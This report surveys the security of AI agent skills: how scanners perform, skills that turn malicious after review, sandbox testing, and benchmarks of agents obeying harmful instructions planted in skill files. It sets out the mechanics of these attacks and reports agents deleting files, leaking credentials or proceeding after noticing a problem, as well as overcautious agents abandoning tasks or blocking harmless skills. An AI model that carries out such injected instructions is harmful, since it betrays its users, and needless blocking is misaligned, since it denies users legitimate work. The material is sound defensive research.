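One scanner's results can also change over time. *Context Matters* used ClawHub data from around March, in which VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the skills it scanned. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot from the end of May, it had flagged about 8%. Skills could hardly have become that much safer in under three months, so the scanning or the way ClawHub recorded the results had probably changed.

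### Tests on skills known to be malicious

Disagreement doesn't reveal which scanner is right. For that, researchers need skills whose nature they already know. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 were real attacks and 3,214 came from a language model that they had write attacks of many kinds. They kept a generated skill only if an agent in a sandbox carried out the harmful behavior. For harmless skills, they took 4,000 of the most downloaded on ClawHub. They then tested 12 scanner configurations, including these six:

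| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | reputation | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

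The scanners that use a language model catch far more attacks, but they also flag about one in six to one in three of the most popular harmless skills. Many harmless skills install helper programs, run commands or ask for access keys, just as malicious ones do. The difference is whether the task justifies the action, and the models often get this wrong.

VirusTotal's score depends heavily on the mix of attacks. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, better than most of the other scanners. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most of the 703 delivered malware through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. These results are a fair measure of how well it catches the attacks criminals have mostly used so far, though antivirus companies had probably had time to learn the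 files from the big campaigns. They are weak evidence of how well it catches attacks written in prose.

VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate may also be misleading, because Guo and colleagues chose harmless skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

Attacks written as prose instructions are harder to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the prose ones. It caught 35.8% of the skills that slant or falsify what the agent writes, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prose attacks. In their results, however, the strongest scanner was Sentry's, which caught 97.6% of those attacks but is prone to false alarms.

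Combining scanners doesn't automatically give better results. Guo and colleagues paired tools for checking software packages with tools for detecting prompt injection, since each covers one half of a skill. When an alarm from either tool was enough, one pair caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to raise an alarm, some pairs caught 5% of the attacks or fewer. Adding these tools to Sentry's scanner didn't improve it either. ClawHub combines other tools, and its reviewer weighs their reports instead of counting alarms, so these results don't directly test its system.

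Published false-alarm rates also depend on which harmless skills the researchers chose. SkillFortify raised no false alarms in Bhardwaj's test, but the harmless skills in that test were generated to contain nothing malicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that skills from real installations, which often run commands and use the network, would be a harder test. When Zhao and colleagues ran SkillFortify on 117 harmless skills, including some of the most installed on ClawHub, it flagged about 80.

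Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, reported a 5% false-alarm rate for their scanner, which traces connections between a skill's files. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the same scanner's false-alarm rate averaged about 60% over five models. The choice of models may explain some of this gap, because the scanner did best with one that Zhao and colleagues didn't use. Zhao and colleagues were also testing it as a competitor to their own scanner.

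False-positive rates vary a lot even when scanners check identical files. In *SkillGate* (2026), three scanners flagged 1.13%, 17.4% and 50.4% of the same 1,500 harmless files. The scanner with the lowest rate is the one the paper introduces.

### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter so much because malicious skills are rare. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, Zhao and colleagues' scanner, SCS, caught 95.2% of the malicious ones (its recall), and 80.2% of its alarms were correct (its precision). This means it caught about 111 malicious skills and raised about 139 alarms in all. The other 27 or 28 alarms were for harmless skills, a false-alarm rate of about 23.5%.

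Half of the skills in that test were malicious. Now suppose that a registry has 10,000 skills and 1% of them are malicious, which is close to the share Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub. With the same error rates, SCS would give these results:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 2,327 | 2,422 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 7,573 | 7,578 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

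Only 95 of the 2,422 alarms would be real, or about 4 in 100. The scanner's error rates haven't changed, but there are 99 harmless skills for every malicious one, so even a moderate error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A clean verdict is more useful than a flag. Of the 7,578 skills that SCS would pass, 5 are malicious, so the risk falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,500. A user who can choose between several similar skills loses little by skipping the flagged ones, even though nearly all are safe. But flagging hurts honest authors whose skills are flagged, and it burdens moderators if they have to review 2,422 skills to find 95 malicious ones. The 1 in 1,500 figure holds only if attackers don't test their skills against the scanner first.

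On ClawHub, SCS did better than this calculation suggests. About a quarter of its alarms there were real, which implies a false-alarm rate of under 3%. The harmless skills in the benchmark were probably harder to judge than the average ClawHub skill, since some were very popular and others came from collections made for testing scanners.

However, most of the real alarms were for skills from the two mass publishers. If SCS raised no false alarms on their skills, only 75 of its other 1,921 alarms were real, or about 4 in 100, as in the worked example. The matching figure is a coincidence, but the cause is similar. SCS had a much lower false-alarm rate than the example, but malicious skills were also much rarer once the two accounts were excluded.

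Wang and colleagues' scanner raised far fewer alarms, flagging 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, few enough for a small team to review. The researchers confirmed 400 by hand, so almost two in three alarms were real. Nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills, so the result doesn't show how many malicious ones the scanner missed.

Lowering the false-alarm rate is the best way to make alarms more useful. If SCS kept its recall but flagged only 1% of harmless skills, about half of its alarms would be real, still assuming that 1% of all skills are malicious. Raising recall from 95% to 100% instead would leave the share of real alarms close to 4 in 100.

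### Skills that change after the check

All of these numbers describe skills on the day of the scan. AIR's June 2026 experiment showed that a result from that day can mean little. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill described as building landing pages with Stitch, Google's design tool, got it accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

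The skill had the agent follow setup instructions on a web page that AIR controlled. During the scans, the page's address led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and the scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those on skills.sh all passed the skill. After many people had installed it, AIR changed the page so that it had the agent download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have taken files.

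The scanners examined only the skill's own files, which never changed, so scanning them again would have given the same result. A careful reviewer might have noticed that the address didn't belong to Google.

AIR's own count of 26,000 agents deserves some doubt, because the company was launching a marketplace for managed skills at the time and had a reason to make the problem look large. But the weakness doesn't depend on that number. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It pointed out that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

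The criminals who cloned popular skills on skills.sh used a similar delay in July, but they changed the skills' own files. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, they set up a lookalike of the organization behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on July 2 and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills. By July 5, the copied skills were collecting installations on skills.sh, and their files were still identical to the originals.

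On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide that presented downloading a credential-stealing program as part of the only supported way to install Paperclip. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and the agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start the tool. People had already installed the skills while they were clean, and that day the skills reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills.

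Pinning would have protected people who had installed the clean version, but not anyone who first installed the skills after July 11. Zenity Labs found the malicious version on August 1 by running skills in a test environment. GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of the report.

The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July. Other people spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. This supports copying what package registries do, at least in watching for changes. But the comparison covers only one attacker, and the packages were malicious from their first upload, which makes them easier to catch than skills that turn malicious later.

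A skill can also change after its owner renames their GitHub account. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly point to GitHub repositories instead of keeping their own copies. A stranger may be able to claim the old account name and publish different files at the old address. The listing then delivers the stranger's files under the same skill name and installation count. GitHub blocks the reuse of only some popular repository names.

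*Context Matters* found seven repositories open to this kind of takeover, containing 121 skills. The affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the vacant account names so that nobody else could, and reported the problem to the registries. They checked only repositories with at least five stars, so there may be more. They describe no case in which an attacker had already taken over one of these repositories.

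The researchers recommend that registries store the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. Fixing an installation to an exact commit should also help, because a new owner can't put different files under the old commit's identifier. Neither measure would have stopped AIR, because the change was made on a web page outside the skill.

### Running a skill before trusting it

Static scanners, which examine files without running them, often miss disguised skills, as Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* explains. Another approach is to run the skill in a sandbox and watch what it does. A skill that steals passwords has to read the passwords and send them somewhere, however harmless its files look, and the operating system can record both steps.

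Zenity (2026) describes AI Total, a free service that runs a skill in a sealed environment with fake credentials, as Liu and colleagues did, and then compares what the skill does with what it claims to do. In a press release for the service, the company says that one malicious skill had gone undetected for several months and been installed more than 250,000 times.

SkillDetonate, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, extends this approach by marking sensitive data when a program reads it and following the mark through files, programs, network connections and the text the agent is working with. This lets it recognize a stolen password even after the skill has encoded it. It also checks for new instructions that a skill writes while running and has the agent carry them out in the same session, which can expose an attack that happens in several stages.

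*Cloak and Detonate* (2026), which introduced SkillDetonate, reports that it caught 96.7% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark and raised false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. It also caught 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills, taken from a set of 703 that Guo and colleagues had collected. The paper left out the other 81 because their attacks couldn't be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, the rate would be 77%.

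VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the full set of 703, so a sandbox doesn't seem to do better on the kinds of attack criminals have mostly used so far. A sandbox does better on attacks that antivirus companies haven't seen or that leave no recognizable file.

SkillDetonate's 2% false-alarm rate is much lower than that of most scanners that use a language model. If 1% of skills are malicious, and the 87.3% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate hold, about 3 in 10 of its alarms would be real. If only one in 1,000 is malicious, that falls to about 4 in 100, so someone would still need to review the alarms.

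Testing each skill takes about two and a half minutes, several times longer than a static scan. One machine would need almost four months to test the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues examined, while a hundred machines would need a little over a day. Running the model would add to the cost. Whether to test every skill therefore seems mainly a question of money, especially since a registry could test each new version just once.

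*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) mentions two precedents for testing at this scale. A system called Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions more than a decade ago, and another system ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Liu and colleagues ran only suspicious skills, while *Beyond Maliciousness* ran every skill in its sample. This takes more work, but it can find attacks that a first scan would miss.

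A sandbox records only what happens during the test, so it can miss malware that detects the test and behaves harmlessly. Wang and colleagues note that some malware may even try to break out of the sandbox. A page like AIR's would also look harmless in a sandbox until somebody changed it, so a registry would have to repeat the test regularly.

The result also depends on the agent that runs the skill. If the agent skips a harmful instruction, the attack never happens and the skill looks clean. According to Help Net Security, this is the main reason SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills, and an attacker could also write text to steer the agent away from the harmful part during the test. A more cautious agent is therefore a worse detector, because a skill it refuses to follow may pass the test and then reach a user whose agent follows it.

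## Whether agents refuse harmful instructions in a skill

A malicious skill that gets past every scanner still needs an agent to act on it. If agents reliably refused harmful steps, attackers could do little with written instructions alone, though they could still do harm through bundled code.

Code already seems to be an easier route for attackers than written instructions. When Guo and colleagues tested their generated malicious skills on an agent, the harmful behavior occurred for 94.5% of the skills that relied on code and 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions. They used failed attempts to improve later ones, so both rates are probably higher than a typical attacker would get. Schmotz and colleagues compared the two routes more directly by moving the same kind of harmful step out of SKILL.md and into a script. The share of test runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's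 instruction rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for attacks that depend on context and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it first.

### The first benchmark

Schmotz and colleagues published SKILL-INJECT, the first benchmark of how agents respond to harmful instructions in skills, in February 2026. They took 23 ordinary skills for work such as editing documents and handling payments, inserted a harmful instruction, and gave the agent a normal task that called for the skill. Afterwards a language model went through the agent's commands and files to judge whether it had done what the attacker wanted and whether it had finished the user's task. The main results cover 82 pairings of an obvious attack with a task and 139 pairings of a context-dependent attack with a task. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller total, 202.)

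The obvious attacks include deleting the user's files and sending phishing links to all of the user's contacts. The researchers ran the context-dependent attacks once with no policy, once with a policy that permitted the step, and once with a policy that forbade it, as in the pptx example. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the inserted instruction.

| Model | Obvious attack | Context-dependent, no policy | Policy permits the step | Policy forbids the step |
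|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |

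An ideal agent would score 0% on the obvious attacks and the forbidden steps and 100% on the permitted ones, but no model came close. The gap between the last two columns, which measures how much the policy changed the agent's behavior, never reached 30 percentage points. The models that took permitted steps most often also tended to take forbidden ones.

Opus 4.5 did worse with permission than without it. It mistook the policy granting permission for part of the attack, and in one run it described the policy as "malicious content injected to appear authoritative". This suspicion was fairly reasonable, since the policy had a heading in capital letters, ended with a demand to comply, and in the backup case named the same unfamiliar server as the skill. The researchers tried other headings, but none reliably helped. The 1.4% therefore partly reflects how the policy looked, and a company that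 writes its policies more naturally might get better results.

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates on most measures, but with no policy it finished only 64.8% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some of its apparent safety may come from failing to get through the skill's instructions.

An attacker can try more than once. The researchers tested 36 of the obvious attacks with the instruction at five different points in the skill and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. By that measure, 66.7% of the attacks succeeded on Sonnet 4.5, 63.9% on Gemini 3 Pro and 38.9% on GPT-5.2, but only 19.4% on Opus 4.5 and 8.3% on Haiku 4.5. Changing the user's task made little difference, which helps an attacker who publishes a skill for strangers and can't know what each user will ask for.

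Attackers also benefited from controlling the skill's description, which enters the system prompt when the agent starts. Across three models, adding one sentence there raised the rate at which agents took forbidden steps from 26.1% to 43.7%. The researchers suggest that the sentence made the harmful step look like part of the skill's normal behavior before the agent considered the warning.

The same models did much better as filters, when shown a skill and asked whether they would recommend using it. Opus 4.5 approved 97.1% of the clean skills and only 4.4% of the ones with an inserted attack. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was the weakest filter and approved 35.3% of the skills with an attack. Judging a skill may be easier than noticing one bad line in the middle of a task. But if one published skill in 100 were malicious, only about a quarter of the skills Opus 4.5 rejected would be malicious, because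 it also rejected 2.9% of the clean ones.

When used as filters, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still rejected every skill when a policy authorized the inserted step, while Gemini 3 Pro approved 63.2%.

### Skill tests since June 2026

SKILL-INJECT covers models from early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released several since. Newer benchmarks use different skills, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, so a lower attack success rate in one of them isn't evidence of progress since February. Comparisons within a single benchmark are more informative.

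SKILL-INJECT used attacks that its researchers had created. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) instead used 263 risky skills that people had published on SkillsMP and skills.rest. Liu and colleagues judged 139 to be plainly malicious and 124 to be risky only in some contexts. They paired each skill with a harmless task that an agent could finish without the unsafe step, and replaced outside services with local stand-ins so that nothing real could be damaged.

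The agent took the unsafe step in 17.1% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 19.4% with GPT-5.4 and 26.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its developer's own agent program. Newer models mostly did better. In Google's program, the rate fell from 52.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system prompt lowered the rates by telling every agent to put the user's goal above the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks. Few real users would give such instructions. The task design raised the rates, because the researchers tried out each task on an agent beforehand and revised it if it didn't expose the risk, so the test probably contains more tempting situations than everyday use.

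Averaged over all 15 combinations of model and agent program, agents took the unsafe step in 22.0% of runs with plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of runs with context-dependent ones. They also warned the user less often about these context-dependent skills. The type of harm made a larger difference. Agents took the unsafe step in 18.5% of runs with skills that sent data out, but in about half of runs with skills meant to widen their own powers or tamper with whatever steers the agent. They warned the user in only 19.0% of the tampering runs.

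Some agents noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 8.0% of runs, counting those where the warning came only after the damage.

An agent can also avoid harm without noticing anything wrong. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, had language models disguise 471 real harmful commands as setup steps in 2,826 skills. They tested the skills on Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, the two agents that Transurban, a toll-road company where two of the researchers work, had made available to its staff. Gemini CLI tried to run the command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. An agent explicitly recognized a safety problem in only 1.99% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the setup step or mentioned it without doing it. Qwen Code also sometimes skipped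 the step because it was irrelevant to the task, which is useful even if the agent never suspects an attack.

The Qwen Code figure is less certain than the Gemini one. Yang and colleagues used three language models as judges, and on Qwen Code's runs the three agreed no more often than by chance. But the majority verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts well.

*MMSkillRisk*, from September, tested the newest models. It ran the same 108 cases with the harmful instruction hidden in images and with it written out in SKILL.md. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex, carried out 59.3% of the written instructions and 81.5% of the ones in images. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, carried out 8.3% and 12.0% in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed the legitimate task in 72.2% of the image cases, so its user would usually have had no reason to suspect anything.

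Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished more of the users' tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol and followed far fewer of the attacks, so more capable agents are not always more obedient. The agent program also mattered. Kimi K3 followed 38.0% of the image attacks in Codex and 17.6% in Claude Code. The gap almost disappeared with written instructions, and two other models did slightly worse in Claude Code.

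MMSkillRisk also measures detection and refusal separately. In Claude Code, Kimi K3 detected the instruction in the image in 99.1% of cases and tried to follow it in 17.6%. The older Kimi K2.6 detected it in only 53.7% of cases, but nearly always followed it when it did. A model like K2.6 could become less safe as it gets better at reading images, unless it also gets better at refusing harmful instructions.

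Differences this large also show up among smaller models that anyone can download. In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) planted the same text in a skill file to try to make seven such models answer forbidden questions. The attack worked about five times as often on the weakest model as on the strongest.

### Tests with web pages and emails

AI developers mostly publish results for the older kind of prompt injection, which comes through content such as web pages and emails. Attack success rates are now low. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who could try 15 times succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports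 average success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna when the attack was in content the agent processed.

Such numbers depend on how strong the attack is, so a success rate of zero may only mean that the attacks tested were too weak. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that two earlier automated attack methods never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or its sibling model Terra. They then trained a stronger attacking model. Given ten tries, it succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, which it had not trained on, and sometimes succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

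Even a robust result of this kind would be weak evidence about skills, because a model can learn to ignore every command in a web page but not every command in a skill. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed in OpenAI's tests but was the most easily fooled system in MMSkillRisk. The tests differ in other ways, so the type of file may not fully explain the gap, but someone choosing an agent shouldn't take a low prompt-injection failure rate as evidence that it will handle a harmful skill well.

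None of the skill benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They can't rule out that the newest models do much better.

### Better models and the cost of refusing

There is a decent case that better models will solve most of this problem. In OpenSkillRisk, newer models took fewer unsafe steps, and not always because they refused more. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. If the same held for instructions in skills, agents could become safer without refusing more harmless instructions.

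In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reports that in cyber-related tests of users' requests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

The case against relying on better models is that they would still lack the information needed to judge context-dependent instructions. Even a very capable model can't tell from the text of the pptx skill whether the company has approved the server, so neither always complying nor always refusing would be right for everyone.

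But an agent has more than two options. It can leave out the doubtful step, finish the rest and tell the user what it skipped. OpenSkillRisk measured how often agents did this:

| Model and agent program | Took the unsafe step | Warned the user and gave up the task | Warned the user and finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 17.1% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 17.9% | 38.4% | 36.1% |
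| GPT-5.4, Codex | 19.4% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 26.6% | 0.4% | 64.3% |

In the remaining runs, the agent finished safely without a warning or failed for technical reasons. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally safe, but Sonnet 4.6 abandoned more than a third of the tasks and GPT-5.4 abandoned none. So agents can refuse harmful instructions while abandoning far fewer tasks. Giving up is sometimes right, for example when the agent needs the user's confirmation to continue, and Claude Code may make it easier to stop.

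An agent can skip a doubtful backup step, since the user can run the backup later. But when the doubtful step is the task itself, as with a skill for publishing a website to an outside host, the agent has to ask the user for approval, which adds to approval fatigue.

Pushing an existing model to be more careful can make it block many harmless skills. Liu, Hui and colleagues wrote a guard skill based on the kinds of attack in their own benchmark and tested it with four models. When agents could choose whether to open the guard, it helped little, because they first had to suspect something. Loading the guard before every task reduced unsafe steps by 11 to 21 points, but agents then wrongly blocked 22.5% of a separate set of 40 harmless skills, compared with 1.88% when the guard was optional.

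Because bad skills are rare, the mandatory guard would block many harmless skills for each unsafe action it prevents. If a company's agents use 1,000 skills and 10 are risky, on these numbers the guard would prevent one or two unsafe actions and block about 220 harmless skills. This might be worth it at a bank, where one stolen key could cost millions, but most people would probably switch the guard off.

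Better models will probably deal with most of the obvious attacks, since no legitimate skill encrypts a user's files and deletes the originals. They should also get better at skipping a doubtful step and still finishing the task. But they will need a trusted source of information about what a company has approved, and experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that providing one is harder than adding a paragraph to the system prompt.

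Even if each agent is unlikely to follow a harmful instruction, a widely used skill can compromise many agents. AIR said its test skill reached 26,000 agents. An instruction that worked on only 2% of them would compromise about 520. An attacker can also test different wordings on the public models that agents use before publishing the one that works best.

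## What a skill brings in with it

A harmful instruction can be in the skill that the user installed or in something that skill uses, such as another skill, a software package or an online service.

Skills refer to one another because many tasks need several procedures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes skill selection for such tasks as choosing and organizing a set of skills, which is harder than finding the single best one. An author can explain every stage of a job in one file, but it is less work to refer the agent to skills that already cover some stages. For example, one skill for hunting threats with Microsoft Defender refers the agent to a general skill, detection-engineering, for designing detection rules. That skill links to two others, one for threat hunting and one for Microsoft Sentinel, another security product, and both link back to it.

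A user who opens the Defender skill's main file can see the name detection-engineering, but not that skill's instructions, the packages it needs, or the other skills it refers to. To find these, they would have to look up each name, work out which skill the author meant, and do the same for every name in the next file.

### The dependency graph

Jia and colleagues represent these connections as a graph. Each skill, package and online service is a point, with arrows to the points it depends on. A dependency is direct if the skill itself refers to it, and transitive if it comes in through another dependency. The arrows can also form loops, as they do around detection-engineering. About 30% of the skills with dependencies have a loop in their graph.

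The researchers built these graphs for 1,434,046 skills, all the ones on SkillsMP in June 2026 that they could download. They wrote a program, SkillDepAnalyzer, to reconstruct the dependencies from the text:

1. The program separates a skill's header from its body and collects every hint of a dependency, such as an install command or the name of another skill.
2. It weighs each hint. An install command is enough to establish that the skill needs a package. A package name in ordinary prose counts only if the package registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding text suggests a need for it. For a reference to another skill, the program looks for the best match by name, repository and file path. It keeps doubtful hints as notes, outside the graph.
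3. It repeats the process for each skill it has found and looks up the packages' own dependencies. It stops when it meets a skill it has already covered, and it doesn't look further into online services.

To test SkillDepAnalyzer, two researchers separately marked the dependencies in 500 skills. They agreed on 1,581 and settled 11 disputed cases by discussion. SkillDepAnalyzer found 98% of the dependencies on the final list, and 92% of those it reported were correct. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 55%, and fewer than half of those it reported were correct. The best of five existing tools for listing package dependencies found 18%, because those tools don't look for skills or services. On 100 skills with chains three to five levels deep, SkillDepAnalyzer found 93% of the dependencies, and 98% of those it reported were correct.

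These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own broad definition of a dependency, which includes optional ones. The researchers also chose the 500 skills to contain plenty of dependencies, so false matches could be more common in the full collection, where most skills have none.

SkillDepAnalyzer found at least one dependency in 36.60% of the skills. Outside services were the most common kind (22.25% of skills), followed by packages (15.48%) and other skills (8.92%). Only 1.40% of skills had a header field that could declare dependencies, such as "dependencies" or "requires", so a tool that read only the headers would miss at least 96% of the skills that have them. Almost every header had a name and a description, but only about a fifth gave a version.

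Anyone who reads only the skill itself will miss many of the packages it brings in. Of the skills with dependencies, 22.42% get packages only through other skills. Rimraf, an npm package for deleting folders, is required directly by 1,495 skills and inherited by another 5,160 from a skill they reuse. Overall, skills inherit about 72% of their npm packages and 73% of their PyPI packages.

Reuse is also unusually concentrated in a few skills and packages. Jia and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everything in a registry has the same number of dependents and close to 1 if nearly all dependents rely on one thing. It was 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 for npm in a 2019 study. The 20 most reused skills accounted for 14.12% of all links between skills. An attacker who took over one of those 20 could reach many users, but 20 skills are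 few enough for a registry to review very carefully.

### One skill and 1,938 components

The skill windows-95-web-designer, for building websites that look like Windows 95, has one of the most extreme dependency graphs. It declares no packages and refers to three other skills. SkillDepAnalyzer followed those references and found 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages, which works out to 645 transitive dependencies for each direct one.

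The skill's own text makes this number look much less alarming. skills.sh's *Windows 95 Web Designer*, the public listing, names three skills under the heading "Do NOT use for": windows-3-1-web-designer for the look of Windows 3.1, and two others for neon "vaporwave" colors or an Apple-style design. *Windows 3.1 Web Designer* refers back to the Windows 95 skill and on to others, including one for creating design systems. skills.sh's *Vaporwave &amp; Glassomorphic UI Designer* refers people who need server code to a skill called backend-architect. A few more steps like these could easily lead to hundreds of packages.

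The three alternatives are probably the three dependencies that SkillDepAnalyzer counted. An agent building a Windows 95 site has no reason to open any of them, so almost none of the 1,938 components would reach the user's computer. Jia and colleagues explain that skills with such large graphs often coordinate a workflow and hand the work to a few other skills. That explanation fits the Defender skill but doesn't seem to fit this one.

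Gen Agent Trust Hub's *windows-95-web-designer* (2026), an audit on skills.sh, rated the skill safe and found no external dependencies in its files. That verdict was probably right, but an audit limited to a skill's own files would give the same result for a skill that did need one of the three, even if that one was malicious.

Most skills bring in very little. The median was half a transitive dependency for each direct one, so a skill with two direct dependencies would typically bring in one more. This figure evidently leaves out the majority of skills, which have no dependencies. For packages alone, the median was zero. But one skill in ten had at least 23 transitive dependencies for each direct one, and one in a hundred had more than 130.

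### Danger signals in dependencies

Jia and colleagues then searched the graphs for signs of danger. Some signs came from public reports of malicious skills, compromised packages and unsafe MCP servers, and others were text patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. The table shows how many skills had each sign anywhere in their graph and how many had it only in a dependency.

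| Sign | Skills affected | Only through a dependency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill that public reports name as malicious | 194 | 26 | 13.40% |
| Pattern: downloads and runs a program | 6,097 | 3,888 | 63.77% |
| Pattern: dangerous code | 3,342 | 2,621 | 78.43% |
| Pattern: prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 | 64.61% |
| Pattern: sends out credentials | 1,189 | 812 | 68.29% |
| The npm package axios | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98.01% |
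| MCP server with a reported problem | 29 | 27 | 93.10% |

The 13.40% in the first row is a share of the 194 affected skills, though the paper's text describes it as "13.40% of skills". That is 26 skills, or about one in 55,000 of the whole collection.

A few of these cases are clearly real. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, a skill that security researchers had already reported as malicious, in a GitHub repository where other skills could call it. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, a malicious MCP server. Other skills in the same repository depend on that skill and so inherit the server without referring to it directly. The researchers reported the problems they confirmed to the developers.

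There are far more pattern matches, but they are not confirmed attacks. Jia and colleagues call them audit signals and inspected only key cases by hand. One skill for managing GitHub repositories matched the pattern for running remote code. Of the 47 skills with that skill in their dependency graph, 44 had the match only because of it. The broad definition of a dependency also inflates these numbers, because a skill that merely recommends an alternative inherits all of the alternative's matches.

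Similarly, most of the skills in the axios row are in danger only if they install a bad release of axios, a popular package that attackers have compromised in the past. This could happen, because the install commands the researchers inspected didn't specify a version.

### Shared names and copied skills

Skills often refer to other skills only by name, and 58.73% of the skills shared their name with at least one other. According to Jia and colleagues, 99.31% of the shared names belonged to skills with different contents, and 88.76% appeared in more than one repository. An agent that looks for a skill by name could therefore find several, and the reference may not show which one the author meant.

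Many of these skills appear to be modified copies. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared the headers, prose and code of 137,470 skills from SkillsMP and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other, and that 95.3% of the similar pairs had different authors. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates. Authors often copy a file, rename, translate or extend it, and publish the result as a new skill.

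Estimates of copying vary a lot. Jia and colleagues found that only 0.52% of their files from SkillsMP were identical to another, whereas Destefanis and colleagues found that about half the files on GitHub were. The collections probably handle repeated files differently. *SkillCenter* (2026) compared text in another way and found near-duplicates for 11.5% of the skills in its own large collection and about 5% of those on ClawHub.

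Zhu and colleagues also estimate that only 56,043 of their 137,470 skills are distinct, but the true number is probably higher. They count two skills as the same if a chain of similar skills connects them, and one of the resulting groups contains 61,651 skills, which can hardly all be versions of one skill.

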